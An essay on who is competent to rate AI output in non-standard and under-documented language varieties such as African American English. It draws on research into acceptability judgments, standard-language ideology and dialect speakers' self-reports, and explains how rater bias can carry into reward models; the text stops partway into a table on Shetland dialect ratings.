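# Who can judge AI output in non-standard and under-documented language varieties

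## Language varieties, standards and the people who rate AI output

Companies that build AI language models hire people, called raters or annotators, to judge the quality of what the models write. Developers use these judgments to train later versions of the model. For text in the English of newspapers and textbooks, developers can find competent raters fairly easily and check their answers against dictionaries and grammars. It is far less clear who is competent to rate text in a regional dialect, a creole or any other form of language that schools and publishers do not use, or how anyone would check the ratings.

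A rater who speaks African American English, a form of English native to many African Americans, may see nothing wrong with the sentence "She be working late". A rater who does not speak it may read the sentence as an error for "She is working late" and give it a lower score. The developer then has to decide whose score should count.

The rater who accepted the sentence is right, at least about the grammar. In African American English, an uninflected "be" marks a repeated action or state, and linguists call it habitual or aspectual "be". APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on the variety, part of an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, translates "Sue be singing" as "Sue usually sings". So "She be working late" means she regularly works late. It can be true even if she isn't working tonight, so the outsider's correction to "is" changes the meaning.

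The rule also excludes some sentences. According to the same chapter, speakers can say "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" as a generalization about churches, but they cannot use "be" this way about one particular pool, because a single pool's location is permanent rather than recurring. An outsider would probably reject both uses, while someone who had only noticed that African American English uses "be" a lot might accept both.

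Outsiders can misread invariant "be" without noticing. Merriam-Webster's *Invariant 'Be'* describes a 1998 study by Janice Jackson, then a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who showed five- and six-year-olds pictures of Sesame Street characters. In one picture Elmo was eating cookies. In another Cookie Monster, who is famous for eating them, lay sick in bed with none. When Jackson asked "Who be eating cookies?", the children who spoke African American English pointed to Cookie Monster, and the children who spoke only standard English pointed to Elmo. When she asked "Who is eating cookies?", the first group switched to Elmo. The children who spoke only standard English had taken "be eating" to mean "is eating", and an adult rater could easily make the same mistake.

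### Varieties, standards and documentation

A variety is any form of a language that a group shares. Regional dialects, ethnic dialects and creoles (languages that grew out of contact between speakers of different languages) are all varieties, and so is the standard. In *Language Standardization & Linguistic Subordination*, Curzan, Queen and colleagues (2023) prefer "variety" to "dialect" or "accent" because it does not rank one form above another.

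The standard variety is the one that schools, government and publishing treat as correct. Curzan and colleagues summarize the usual account of how a language acquires one, which comes from the sociolinguist Einar Haugen and has four stages:

- Selection: one dialect, usually that of people with money or power, comes into wider use.
- Elaboration: its vocabulary and written styles grow to cover law, science and other new purposes.
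- Codification: rules accumulate that reduce variation among its users.
- Acceptance: schools, media and administration adopt it, and a command of it becomes a qualification for jobs.

A standard can emerge without anyone planning it. In the United States, broadcasters of the early and middle twentieth century settled on a roughly Midwestern pronunciation because it was neither Southern nor Northeastern. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) adopts earlier sociolinguists' account, in which a standard differs from ordinary habits of speech because institutions enforce it.

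A non-standard variety has its own regular grammar, but institutions do not treat the variety as correct. Nearly all linguists agree that the grammar is regular. During a public dispute over the place of African American English in Oakland, California, schools, the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) described the variety as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". In *The standard language myth*, Lippi-Green objects to the label "non-standard" because it measures all other varieties against the standard and ranks them below it. Lippi-Green proposes "mainstream" and "non-mainstream" instead, but concedes that the older terms are too entrenched to replace.

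An under-documented variety has little or no reference grammar, dictionary, agreed spelling or collection of texts. Non-standard varieties are often under-documented, but the two properties are separate. For example, Anderson, Bjorkman, Denis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Thinking about standards and "proper" grammar* that more than 90 percent of people in Haiti speak Kreyòl, which has a consistent grammar and spelling, yet public schools there teach in French. According to Platzgummer and colleagues, over 40 million people speak varieties of Kurdish, which are written in several ways, and some of these varieties have almost no presence in language technology. Most of the world's languages have no standardized form.

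Documentation gives a developer something to check a rater's judgment against. A developer who trusts neither rater on "She be working late" can look up the construction. In the online atlas eWAVE, *Datapoint Rural African American Vernacular English/Invariant be as habitual marker* classes the feature as "neither pervasive nor extremely rare" in the rural form of the variety. The entry names one informant, the linguist Walt Wolfram, so it is also a person's judgment, but other linguists can examine and dispute his evidence. Where no such record exists, the developer has only the raters' word. If two raters disagree, one of them may be mistaken, or they may come from towns where people speak differently, and the developer has no reference to help determine which.

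Even African American English, which linguists have studied for decades, has gaps in its documentation. Previlon, Rozet and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Syntactic Dependencies in Disambiguation*, tried to train software to recognize habitual "be" and found that WordNet, a standard electronic dictionary, does not list the meaning. In their sample from the first public corpus of African American speech, released only in 2018, about one "be" in nine was habitual, so even a real collection of speech yields few examples. Ordinary spelling also hides distinctions. APiCS Online capitalizes the marker in "Sue BIN singing" (she started long ago and is still singing) because stress distinguishes it from another, unstressed word, and a rater reading plain text does not hear the stress.

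The published rules are also incomplete. Merriam-Webster notes that scholars including H. Samy Alim and William Labov have described non-habitual uses of "be", such as for emphasis, and that researchers still disagree about whether these are one "be" or several. A rater who accepts a sentence that the textbook rule excludes may know of a use that the textbook omits. A reference grammar can help identify careless raters, but it should not automatically take precedence over a good rater's judgment.

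Judgment can go badly wrong when the judge knows a neighbouring variety and nobody checks. Anderson and colleagues mention a Black deaf man in the United States who used Black ASL, a variety of American Sign Language. The people who assessed him could sign, but they mistook his signing for incoherence and labelled him as having no language. He spent decades in an institution. A developer who asks only whether a rater "speaks English" or "speaks German" risks a milder version of the same mistake.

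### The belief that one variety is better

Raters may mark down "She be working late" because they do not know the rule it follows, or because they believe English of this kind is wrong whatever its rules are. Linguists call the belief that one uniform variety is inherently better or more correct than the others standard-language ideology. James Milroy and Lesley Milroy did much to define it, and *The Ideology of the Standard Language* (Milroy, 2007) starts from uniformity. A standard accepts only one form where speakers use several, such as "you were" rather than "you was". Either form would provide uniformity, so the choice is arbitrary in purely linguistic terms. If history had favoured "I seen it", that would be the correct form. People who grow up with a standard do not experience it as arbitrary. They treat its rules as facts about the language, assume that everybody agrees, and see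 no need to justify rejecting other forms.

Milroy adds that prestige belongs first to groups of speakers, and that people transfer it to the forms those speakers use. Lippi-Green's chapter supplies evidence for this. The 1993 edition of Merriam-Webster's Collegiate Dictionary defined standard English by the usage of "the educated", and its pronunciation editor listened to news, interviews and talk shows to find out what that usage was. Lippi-Green objects that few people, educated or not, ever speak on the air, and compares the spoken standard to a unicorn, which most people can draw although nobody has met one. The chapter also reports a survey in which Dennis Preston asked 76 young white people from southern Indiana to rank the fifty states, New York City and Washington, DC by how correct their English was. The respondents had no sentences to judge, but found the task easy enough. They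 put their own region among the best and Mississippi last, and they agreed about Mississippi more than about any other place.

In *Monoglot 'Standard' in America*, Silverstein (1987) describes the United States as having "a culture of monoglot standardization" and observes that people on both sides of language disputes frame these disputes as the standard against something else. This framing makes the standard central, even when the speaker means to attack it.

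Speakers of non-standard varieties can hold this belief too, since they go to the same schools, so hiring them as raters may not solve the problem. Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Language subordination*, argue that teachers and self-appointed experts present language as too complicated for ordinary speakers to understand, and that many people therefore come to believe they speak their own language badly. Instructions can also push raters towards the standard. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, writes that developers typically tell annotators to put correctness, accuracy and consistency first, and that this favours standard English. The account is plausible, but Ugwuanyi cites no actual guidelines to support it. A rater who sees the word "correct" with no further explanation will probably apply the rules taught at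 school.

There is also a reasonable case for having a standard that does not depend on the ideology. Milroy, a critic of the ideology, points out that people over a wide area understand a standard variety where they might not understand a local one, and that laws, contracts and official notices need wording that varies little from place to place. Milroy compares this to agreed weights and measures. This case is compatible with the linguists' claim about grammar. One can think that a tax notice should use standard English and also that "She be working late" is a well-formed sentence. The case for a standard gives a rater a reason to prefer it for particular purposes and readers, but no grounds for calling the sentence an error.

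Intelligibility is a weaker argument when it rests on a listener's own report. Barrett and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Lindemann of conversations between native English speakers and Korean students. When the native speaker had a neutral or positive attitude to Korean-accented English, communication succeeded and the participants said so. When the attitude was negative, a third of the attempts failed, but the participants rated all of them as failures. The study looked at non-native speech, so it applies only loosely to raters reading text. Still, a rater who reports that an output is "hard to follow" may be expressing an attitude to the language variety as well as difficulty understanding it.

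### From a rating to a reward model

Developers ask raters for two main kinds of work. One is evaluation, which measures a model without changing it. The rater reads an output and scores it, perhaps from 1 to 5 for fluency or helpfulness, and the developer averages many scores to compare models or decide whether one is ready for release.

The other is comparison for training, where the rating changes what a model will write. The developer takes a prompt, such as a request for dialogue between two colleagues, and has a model answer it twice. A rater reads both answers and picks the better one, usually following written guidelines. The developer stores the prompt, both answers and the choice. A large set of these records is called preference data.

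The developer uses these data to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers that raters chose tend to get higher numbers than those they passed over. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers train the language model on preference data directly, and some replace part of the human rating with an LLM judge, a language model that rates answers.

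The reward model scores far more text than any rater reads, so raters' habits can affect the scores of text they never saw. Suppose one answer contains "She be working late" and the other "She's always working late", and raters mostly choose the second. The reward model may learn to give lower scores to habitual "be" in general. Researchers have measured bias against African American English in existing reward models. If developers record only which answer raters chose, and not why, they cannot tell from that record where such a bias came from.

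### What the judge is there to decide

The reason matters because "which is better?" can stand for at least three questions. A developer may want to know whether a text belongs to the variety. Ugwuanyi describes an experiment in which Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The result exaggerated the features of Nigerian English and relied on Nigerian Pidgin, a different variety. Someone who knows both varieties would notice this, but someone who knows neither might find the text convincingly Nigerian.

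A developer may instead want to know whether the text is accurate, clear and suited to its purpose. Text can pass as authentic without meeting these criteria. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026) mainly contributes a taxonomy of the ways AI systems favour standard varieties, but it also cites research on ChatGPT's output in Singlish, an English-based creole of Singapore, and in text that mixes Southeast Asian languages. Some of that output sounded natural but contained errors of meaning that native speakers could detect.

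Fluency in a variety does not settle whether a model should write in it at all. Smith and colleagues also cite a study in which speakers of African American English preferred chatbots that used mainstream English to ones that used their own variety. A person can know that "She be working late" is good African American English and still not want to hear it from a bank's customer-service software. Platzgummer and colleagues call the decision whether models should handle non-standard varieties political rather than technical, which suggests that it belongs more to the variety's speakers as a whole than to those a company hires as raters.

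A rater who rejects "She be working late" may think it is bad English, good African American English used in the wrong place, or an imitation of a variety that a model shouldn't use. The preference data look the same in all three cases.

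## What an acceptability judgment measures

To find out how a grammar works, linguists often ask a speaker how natural or possible a sentence sounds, a practice much older than rating AI output. They call the answer an acceptability judgment. Like a rater's choice between two outputs, it is a single response that could have several causes.

Acceptability is how good a sentence seems to a speaker who reads or hears it. One possible cause of that impression is the speaker's grammar, the system of rules in their mind. A sentence is grammatical for them if those rules generate it. Linguists generally assume that speakers cannot inspect these rules and can only report an impression. For this reason, according to Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, nobody can strictly speaking give a "grammaticality judgment",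 although linguists often use the phrase. Schütze and Sprouse (2011) compare the impression to one of brightness or pain, which an experimenter has to ask about because it cannot be measured directly. A linguist's blog post, *The deep difference between acceptable and grammatical* (2016), describes acceptability as the scale on which speakers place sentences, and grammaticality as part of the linguist's explanation of where they place them.

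A sentence can be grammatical but unacceptable, or the reverse. *Naive v. expert intuitions* (Dąbrowska 2010) gives some well-known examples. "The horse raced past the barn fell" is grammatical (the horse that someone raced past the barn fell over), but it is so hard to process that people reject it. "Watched some TV, then went to bed" is an acceptable answer to a question about last night, although it has no subject and is ungrammatical on the usual analysis.

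Some linguists would drop the distinction. Dąbrowska quotes Sam Featherston's complaint that nobody has a criterion for drawing it, so a linguist can count a judgment as grammatical evidence when it suits a theory and explain it away when it doesn't. That is a fair criticism of how linguists argue, but even without the distinction, a low rating has more than one possible cause.

### From the sentence to the rating

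In *The empirical base of linguistics* (2019, first published in 1996), Schütze treats judging a sentence as a task that draws on general mental abilities as well as knowledge of the language. The sentence, the procedure, and the person judging all influence the judgment.

A speaker may judge a sentence on a meaning that the researcher did not intend. *Bilingual influences and sources of variability in acceptability judgments* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely case in Chinese. A linguist had marked a sentence containing the verb *huí*, "return", as unacceptable. The verb can also mean "reply", and with that meaning the objection no longer applies. The participants saw no context, so the researchers could not tell which meaning they had judged. Raters who misread habitual "be" likewise judge a meaning that the writer did not intend.

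The speaker also has to hold the sentence in memory while interpreting it. Hu and colleagues found that longer grammatical sentences got lower ratings, but found no such effect for ungrammatical ones. Plausibility also affects judgments. Schütze cites evidence that people judge a sentence partly by imagining a situation in which someone might say it, and suggests that people who are better at this may judge differently.

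Frequency has a similar effect. In recordings of spoken British English, Dąbrowska found that questions like "What do you think you're doing?" almost always contain "do you think" or "did you say". English literature students rated questions of this typical form 4.31 out of 5 on average. Syntax textbooks also treat questions like "What would Claire believe that Jo thinks he said at the court hearing?" as grammatical, but the students rated these only 2.54. They gave about the same rating to sentences the textbooks call ungrammatical, such as "What did you say that works even better?" (2.50). Some of the drop probably reflects how hard the sentences are to understand rather than how rare they are. Frequency may be a particular problem for varieties that people seldom write, since even a well-formed sentence can look odd to someone who has rarely seen the variety in print.

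Finally, a judgment may reflect the speaker's opinions about how people ought to write. The same students rated sentences like "But you think the witness will say something if they don't intervene" only 3.57, while linguists rated them 4.86. Dąbrowska suggests that the students may have remembered being told not to begin a sentence with "but", or been unable to think of a situation in which anyone would say such a sentence. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. Speakers of non-standard varieties have heard many more such rules about their own speech.

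The procedure can also change how people rate the same sentences. Schütze describes an experiment in which Nagata had people rate sentences, look at each one ten more times while thinking about its grammaticality, and rate it again. Other experiments had found that this repetition makes people stricter, and in Nagata's experiment it did so for those with a more analytical cognitive style. Nagata then told the participants that their ratings differed from those of the average college student, and the ratings became more lenient. Ratings can also vary with traits that recruiters are unlikely to ask about. In an experiment by Cowart, right-handed people with left-handed close relatives were more tolerant of sentences like "What did the scientist criticize Max's proof of?" than other right-handed people were. Schütze thinks such differences between people are generally small compared with the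 effects of the sentences themselves.

### Building a judgment task

Since a rating has so many possible causes, experimenters try to hold all but one constant. They usually do this with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ, as far as possible, only in the property under test. To test knowledge of habitual "be", for example, an experimenter might compare "She be working late most nights" with "She be working late right now", which the usual rule excludes. Someone who dislikes "be" in general would mark down both sentences, so only a higher rating for the first would suggest that the person knows the rule.

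One pair of sentences is not enough, because a single odd word can distort the judgment. Sprouse and colleagues wrote eight versions of each sentence type, keeping the vocabulary the same within nearly every pair. They divided the versions among participants so that each person saw a given type only once and could not develop a habit of responding to it. Experimenters often add fillers, unrelated sentences that disguise the purpose of the test. Sprouse and colleagues did not need them, because each list already contained a hundred sentence types, about half of them supposedly good. They began each rating list with six practice sentences, not identified as practice, that ranged from good to bad, so that participants saw the whole range before the real items.

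When a sentence's acceptability depends on its meaning, participants need context. For such sentences, Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, gave Japanese participants short scenarios, such as one in which Taro took an exam and Jiro did not. Their instructions are also a useful model for work on non-standard varieties. They told participants that a sentence was acceptable if it would not sound out of place when a native speaker said it in conversation, even if official language institutions would not approve of it. Participants then rated each sentence from 1, "very bad", to 7, "very good". Because some people give high numbers to everything and others use only the middle of the scale, the researchers subtracted each person's average from that person's ratings and divided the results by the standard deviation of those ratings.

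The subtler the contrast, the more speakers a test needs. When Linzen and Oseki repeated their analysis with only 20 participants in each language, the number of published contrasts they could confirm fell from seven to four in Hebrew and from ten to seven in Japanese. They concluded that contrasts this subtle may need about a hundred people. For clear contrasts, they cite a calculation by Mahowald and colleagues that seven speakers are enough if they judge seven different versions of a contrast and all agree. Recruiting seven people is realistic for a variety with few available speakers, though a hundred may be too many.

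### Four ways to ask

Experimenters can put the question in several formats, and each format loses some information.

| Format | What the speaker does | What the answer does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Says whether "She be working late" is acceptable | How good or bad it is, or how strict the speaker is being |
| Likert scale | Gives it a number, often from 1 to 7, on a scale with labelled ends | Whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4 |
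| Magnitude estimation | Compares it with a reference sentence worth, say, 100, so that a sentence twice as good scores 200 | Whether the speaker really used the reference sentence as a unit |
| Forced choice | Picks the better of two sentences | Whether both are good or both are bad |

Sprouse and colleagues report that magnitude estimation, a method from the study of perception, has not given finer measurements than a Likert scale, although its advocates hoped it would. People treat it as a Likert scale without an upper limit, and their answers are slightly noisier. Of the three methods Sprouse and colleagues tested, forced choice is the most sensitive to a difference between two matched sentences, because participants compare the sentences themselves. However, *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (2018) compared several methods and found that Likert scales were among the most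 stable and needed fewer participants than forced choice or magnitude estimation. A scale is probably the better choice for measuring how good each sentence is, rather than which of two is better.

The pairwise comparisons that produce preference data are a kind of forced choice, so they too record which option people prefer but not how acceptable either one is. Linzen and Oseki's ratings show how much information this can lose. In Hebrew, "The books disappeared from the library" averaged 6.81 out of 7 with the subject first and 6.06 with the verb first, an order that a linguist had marked as ungrammatical. In Japanese, "Who bought what why?" averaged 2.89 and "What did John buy why?" averaged 2.24. If participants had only chosen between the sentences in each pair, both results would probably have looked like a preference for the first sentence. The choices would not have shown that participants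 rated the verb-first Hebrew sentence highly and even the preferred Japanese sentence poorly.

### Do published judgments hold up?

Most judgments in syntax articles come from the author, perhaps with advice from a few colleagues. Critics have long suspected that many of them are wrong. Sprouse and colleagues tested this by randomly sampling 150 American English contrasts from the 2001 to 2010 issues of *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal. They recruited 936 people online, 312 for each of three methods. One contrast was a duplicate, which left 149.

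The share of contrasts that ordinary speakers confirmed ranged from 85 to 99 percent, depending on the method and the statistical test. The researchers' preferred estimate, from forced choice, is 95 percent, with a margin of error of a little over 5 points. In the forced-choice task, participants significantly preferred the same sentence as the linguist in 141 contrasts and the other sentence in four, and the remaining four results were inconclusive.

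This is good evidence that a few careful experts can predict what a large group of speakers will report, but weaker evidence that either group is right. Sprouse and colleagues point out that two methods can agree because they share a bias. Their participants had to have grown up in the United States with parents who spoke English at home, but this requirement did not establish which variety of English they spoke. The sample also left out judgments about what a sentence means, which made up about 23 percent of the English data in the journal. "Be working" and "is working" differ in meaning, so the 95 percent figure does not cover that contrast.

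English also has unusually many linguists to catch mistakes. Linzen and Oseki suspected that judgments in other languages get less scrutiny, since a journal may struggle to find a reviewer who both speaks the language and knows the theory. They chose 14 published contrasts in Hebrew and 14 in Japanese that looked doubtful to them as native speakers, and added four uncontroversial ones in each language. Volunteers recruited through Facebook, 76 for Hebrew and 98 for Japanese, confirmed all eight uncontroversial contrasts, but seven of the doubtful ones in Hebrew and ten in Japanese. In two of the Hebrew failures, they significantly preferred the sentence the linguist had marked as bad.

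These figures are not comparable with the 95 percent for English, because Linzen and Oseki picked contrasts that they expected to fail. They estimate there were dozens of unproblematic judgments for every doubtful one. They tried to find a fairer comparison in English, but the results conflicted. Only one of 13 English sentences that the original linguists had marked as uncertain failed, while 11 of the 20 English contrasts with the smallest effects failed on the same kind of scale. The study therefore does not establish that Hebrew and Japanese judgments are less reliable than English ones, but it does show that one knowledgeable native speaker can pick out doubtful judgments fairly well, which is encouraging for varieties where a large experiment is impossible.

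One of the study's contrasts, on the order of the adjectives in the Hebrew for "a brown Swiss cow", shows what can happen when few readers know the language. Another linguist had challenged the judgment in a 2001 footnote, but a later paper on Welsh cited the contrast without mentioning the disagreement. Researchers who did not speak Hebrew could not check the judgment, and a developer consulting the only published description of a small variety would be in the same position.

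A judgment that other speakers don't confirm may still be correct. Linzen and Oseki discuss an objection by Den Dikken and colleagues, who argue that a linguist's judgments describe that linguist's own grammar, so other people's ratings are irrelevant. If the speakers had come from two dialects with opposite preferences, their ratings should have formed two clusters. Linzen and Oseki found only one, but they concede that the ratings would not have revealed a small group who shared the linguist's grammar.

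Hu and colleagues compared acceptability judgments from speakers with different backgrounds. They sampled 337 contrasts in Mandarin Chinese from 68 articles in ten journals and collected usable ratings from 187 people who grew up in Beijing and 191 Cantonese-Mandarin bilinguals from Guangzhou. The Beijing group confirmed 85.8 percent of the contrasts and the Guangzhou group 86.4 percent. The researchers then gave the unconfirmed contrasts to new participants as forced choices, which raised the overall share confirmed to 92 percent. Beijing and Guangzhou speakers reached different verdicts on 26 contrasts in the ratings and on ten in the forced-choice tests. The Guangzhou speakers tended to separate good from bad sentences a little less sharply.

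Hu and colleagues conclude that linguists may have put too much weight on the monolingual "ideal" native speaker. The evidence supports this for Standard Mandarin, but both groups were judging a standard they shared, and the experiments do not show whether Beijing speakers could judge Cantonese. Hu and colleagues also note that the Yale Grammaticality Project, which selects constructions likely to vary, has found clear differences between speakers of different varieties of English. For example, some Americans accept "The car needs washed" and others reject it. A random sample from articles about a standard language will contain few sentences like that, so people can agree closely on the sample and still disagree sharply about dialect grammar.

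### Linguists and other speakers

Even when ordinary speakers and linguists agree about which of two sentences is better, they can disagree about how good each one is. An early and much-cited comparison, Spencer's *Differences between linguists and nonlinguists in intuitions of grammaticality-acceptability* (1973), collected non-linguists' judgments of 150 example sentences from the literature. According to Dąbrowska, the non-linguists agreed with one another on over 80 percent of the sentences but with the published judgments on only half. Dąbrowska adds that this may not reflect a real difference between the groups, since each published judgment came from an individual and individuals are less reliable than averages. A 1977 study of Dutch word order by Snow and Meijer found a correlation of 0.89 between the two groups' judgments. The linguists may have had no reason to judge those sentences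 differently, because no major theory depended on them.

Dąbrowska's experiment compared 38 linguists with the 38 literature students on the same 72 sentences. On average, the linguists rated sentences that are grammatical according to textbooks 4.64 out of 5 and ungrammatical ones 1.77, while the students rated them 3.67 and 1.98. The difference was clearest for questions like the one about Claire and the court hearing. Linguists rated these 3.95, well above the 2.28 they gave to "What did you say that works even better?", whereas the students rated the two types almost the same.

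Dąbrowska had asked the linguists to set aside their professional knowledge, and several said they found this extremely difficult. They may have relied on a belief that a rule holds whatever words fill the sentence. They may also have got used to strange sentences by reading so many in textbooks. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the linguists were also older and more educated than the students.

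Schütze collects other reasons to distrust experts. Linguists may unconsciously favour their own theories, and long exposure can blunt their intuitions. Chomsky once said he had worried so much about whether "very" could go with "surprised" that he "no longer had a firm opinion about it". But Schütze also notes that training may help linguists set aside distractions such as an implausible meaning. The philosopher Michael Devitt goes further, arguing that linguists' intuitions are more reliable because their theories are better. Gross and Culbertson, in *Revisited Linguistic Intuitions*, dispute this and cite their own earlier experimental evidence against it. A difference between the two groups does not by itself show which one to trust. A linguist may be better at identifying what is wrong with a sentence, but the evidence gives no reason to put a linguist's impression of how natural it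 sounds above the impressions of people who speak the variety.

### From sentences to AI output

A person who rates AI output works under very different conditions from a participant in these experiments. An answer may run to several paragraphs, with one habitual "be" among hundreds of words. The rater compares two answers on accuracy, usefulness and style together, and they usually differ in all three. Rating tasks rarely include fillers or control items. A developer can therefore learn very little about any particular construction from the rater's choice, and almost nothing about how reliable that choice is from the 95 percent figure for matched English sentences.

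Collecting more comparisons does not necessarily help. Suppose a model makes more factual mistakes when it writes in African American English than when it writes in standard English. Raters with no objection to the variety would still reject more of those answers because of the mistakes. Across thousands of comparisons, habitual "be" would appear more often in the rejected answers, and a reward model could learn to give lower scores to answers that use it.

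The method of matched pairs does carry over. A developer could prepare two versions of an answer, identical except that one has "She be working late" and the other "She usually works late". If raters who understand both sentences regularly choose the second version, their reason cannot be the accuracy of the rest of the answer, but the developer would still have to ask them what it is.

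## How speakers misjudge their own variety

Raters can give a developer useful reasons for rejecting a sentence only if they can describe their own speech accurately. Speakers of non-standard varieties sometimes can't. Some reject sentences they say themselves, usually because they are comparing them with the standard. Others accept sentences nobody in their community says, because the dialect is part of their identity and they believe older or more rural people say them.

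### Rejecting sentences that one says

In Philadelphia and much of the American Midland, people use "anymore" in positive sentences to mean "nowadays", as in "Cars are sure expensive anymore". Labov (1996) reports in *When Intuitions Fail* that white Philadelphians of every social class talk this way and that the form carries no obvious stigma. Yet in 1973 and 1974 Labov's team identified 12 people who used it freely in conversation but denied it when asked directly. One of them, a 58-year-old builder named Jack Greenberg, was so convincing that Labov accepted the denial as a true description of his grammar. Two weeks later someone overheard Greenberg ask a plumber, "Do you know what's a lousy show anymore? Johnny Carson." A 42-year-old woman said she had never heard the expression, though she had used it earlier in the same interview.

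Labov does not fully understand why this happens. Speakers may suppress any form they perceive as regional, whether or not anyone looks down on it. But "The car needs washed" is regional too, and people report on it much more reliably.

In African American English the influence of the standard is easier to see. Speakers can use "ain't" for "didn't", as in "I ain't see the fight". In recordings Labov's team made in South Harlem in the 1960s, most groups of young speakers used it in a third to a half of their negative past-tense sentences. But in a 1984 survey, mostly of University of Pennsylvania students, Black respondents accepted it only about as often as "I ain't really wanna do that", which Labov classes as ungrammatical in every variety. *‘When intuitions (don’t) fail’* (Jamieson, Smith and colleagues, 2024) puts acceptance of both at 40 to 50 percent.

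The same survey included the sentence "She BIN married", which implies that she is still married. The linguist John Rickford had earlier asked adults in West Philadelphia whether she was still married, and Black adults said yes 85 percent of the time and white adults 37 percent. The Black students in the survey gave this interpretation far less often than Rickford's Black adults, and only slightly more often than white students who had little contact with Black people. A group of 23 white respondents with many Black friends or schoolmates gave it more often than the Black students did. Labov concludes that daily contact with general American English had suppressed the Black students' knowledge of the form. Mispronunciation may also have contributed to the result, since the students who read the question aloud did not know the variety and had to practise stressing "BIN". The result counts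 against assuming that native speakers always report best on their own variety, but one sentence and 23 people are weak evidence for preferring outsiders.

Labov also describes a Swedish experiment by Janson and Schulman that supports the idea that a standard can interfere. Speakers from Lycksele, in the north, pronounce four short front vowels where Stockholm speakers have three. When they sorted artificial vowels into Swedish categories, they used only three, as a Stockholm speaker would. When the experimenters presented the sounds as syllables of American English, their answers became much more like those of other northerners. Presumably they could hear the difference all along but applied the Stockholm norm when they thought of the sounds as Swedish. But speakers of other northern dialects with four vowels do not show this effect, and nobody has explained why.

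How speakers report their dialect may depend partly on whether it gives them a choice of forms. Cornips and Poletto (2005), in *On standardising syntactic elicitation techniques (part 1)*, compare two large surveys of dialect grammar, one in the Dutch-speaking area and one in northern Italy. Many northern Italian dialects require a word like "that" after the question word in an indirect question. Standard Italian forbids it, but speakers of these dialects supply it every time. When a dialect allows two forms and the standard allows only one of them, speakers tend to offer the one the standard also allows. In the Dutch province of Limburg, for example, people can say either "Jan drank a beer in two minutes" or, roughly, "Jan drank himself a beer in two minutes". Standard Dutch excludes the second. A written questionnaire found it in only two of 35 locations, although it is acceptable in the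 local dialects. If a developer asked people in Limburg to write example sentences, the results might be correct dialect but lack some of its most distinctive grammar.

Labov regards judgments as reliable for the great majority of the sentences linguists cite, and says that speakers seem to recognize habitual "be" without much trouble. But he objects that nobody can yet predict which judgments will be wrong, and a wrong one may be the opposite of the facts. The Scots Syntax Atlas allows a more systematic check because it holds both ratings of 200 dialect features and 275 hours of conversation from the same 500-plus speakers across Scotland. Jamieson and colleagues compared the two kinds of data for three features and found that ratings clearly matched speech for some but not for others. They attribute the differences to how noticeable a feature is, how much stigma it carries and what it means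 for local identity.

### The social cost of a missing "is"

A speaker can also know a form well and still think less of a person who uses it. In African American English, "She my piano teacher" is as grammatical as "She's my piano teacher". Linguists call the missing "is" copula absence. Bender (2004), in *On the Boundaries of Linguistic Competence*, used a matched-guise experiment to test how it affects listeners' opinions of a speaker. In this kind of experiment, the same person records both versions, and listeners rate the person rather than the sentence. Four women who spoke both African American English and standard English recorded the test sentences, and four more recorded fillers. The 35 listeners, from a psychology course at a Californian community college, rated each recording on seven scales, such as how well educated or how likeable the woman sounded.

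As a group, the listeners rated the women lower on every scale except "comical" when "is" was missing from their speech. The 11 listeners who spoke African American English themselves also rated the women as less educated, less likeable, less reliable and likely to have worse jobs, but not clearly as less polite or less confident. Four of the 11 showed no clear reaction on any scale.

Bender offers two explanations. One is linguistic insecurity, which usually means a speaker's doubt that their own usage is correct. The other is the setting. A white experimenter ran the sessions on a computer in a college office, and the listeners may have reported what they took to be society's opinion rather than their own. The experiment cannot separate the two. Paid rating work for a technology company probably resembles that setting more than it resembles a conversation at home, so the second explanation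 matters as much as the first.

The experiment also tested a pattern that the listeners probably could not have described. Speakers of African American English leave out "is" more often before a verb, as in "She teachin me piano", than before a noun. Where the African American listeners reacted to the presence of "is", they rated "She's teachin me piano" higher than "She's my piano teacher". Keeping the "is" apparently affected their ratings more where speakers more often drop it. Listeners who knew the variety only from hip-hop or from school did not make this distinction. The sample was small and the experiment used only one set of sentences, so Bender calls the findings suggestive rather than conclusive. If they hold up, a person can know a form in detail and still mark it down. Jamieson and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2017 study by Blanchette, whose participants rejected sentences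 with double negatives but rated some types slightly higher than others, in a pattern that showed they knew the rules.

### Accepting sentences that nobody says

Speakers can also use or accept a dialect feature where the traditional dialect does not allow it, which linguists call hyperdialectalism. For example, on the border between England and Wales, where people have been losing the "r" after vowels, some speakers in the traditional "r" areas pronounce an "r" in "last", which never had one.

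Jamieson (2020), in *Viewing dialect change through acceptability judgments*, found the same tendency in ratings by speakers of the Shetland Islands' dialect of Scots, which is losing features from one generation to the next. Jamieson recruited 20 speakers through friends of friends, ten aged 18 to 30 and ten aged 55 or over. All had grown up in Shetland with at least one Shetland parent, and none had lived elsewhere for long. Each rated 400 sentences in two sittings.

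The procedure followed most of the advice that dialect researchers give. A local speaker conducted the interviews and read out a short scenario for each sentence. The participant then pressed a key to hear a recording of the sentence by a 21-year-old Shetlander, so everyone heard the same intonation. Jamieson labelled only the ends of the five-point scale, with 1 as "unusual; sounds weird; no one says that" and 5 as "totally natural; I say that; people around me say that". Participants could discuss each rating with the interviewer, which produced 1,150 comments for analysis.

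Jamieson mainly studied a particle, "-n", that Shetlanders attach to verbs like "can" and "will". Both age groups accept it in tags such as "You can drive, can'n you?" Older speakers also use it in questions where they expect a particular answer, like "Did'n you like that pizza place?", but this use is dying out. Jamieson analysed "can'n", "do'n" and "will'n" separately because they are clearly local, whereas "did'n" sounds much like standard "didn't".

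| Sentence type | Younger speakers: mean (median) | Older speakers: mean (median) |
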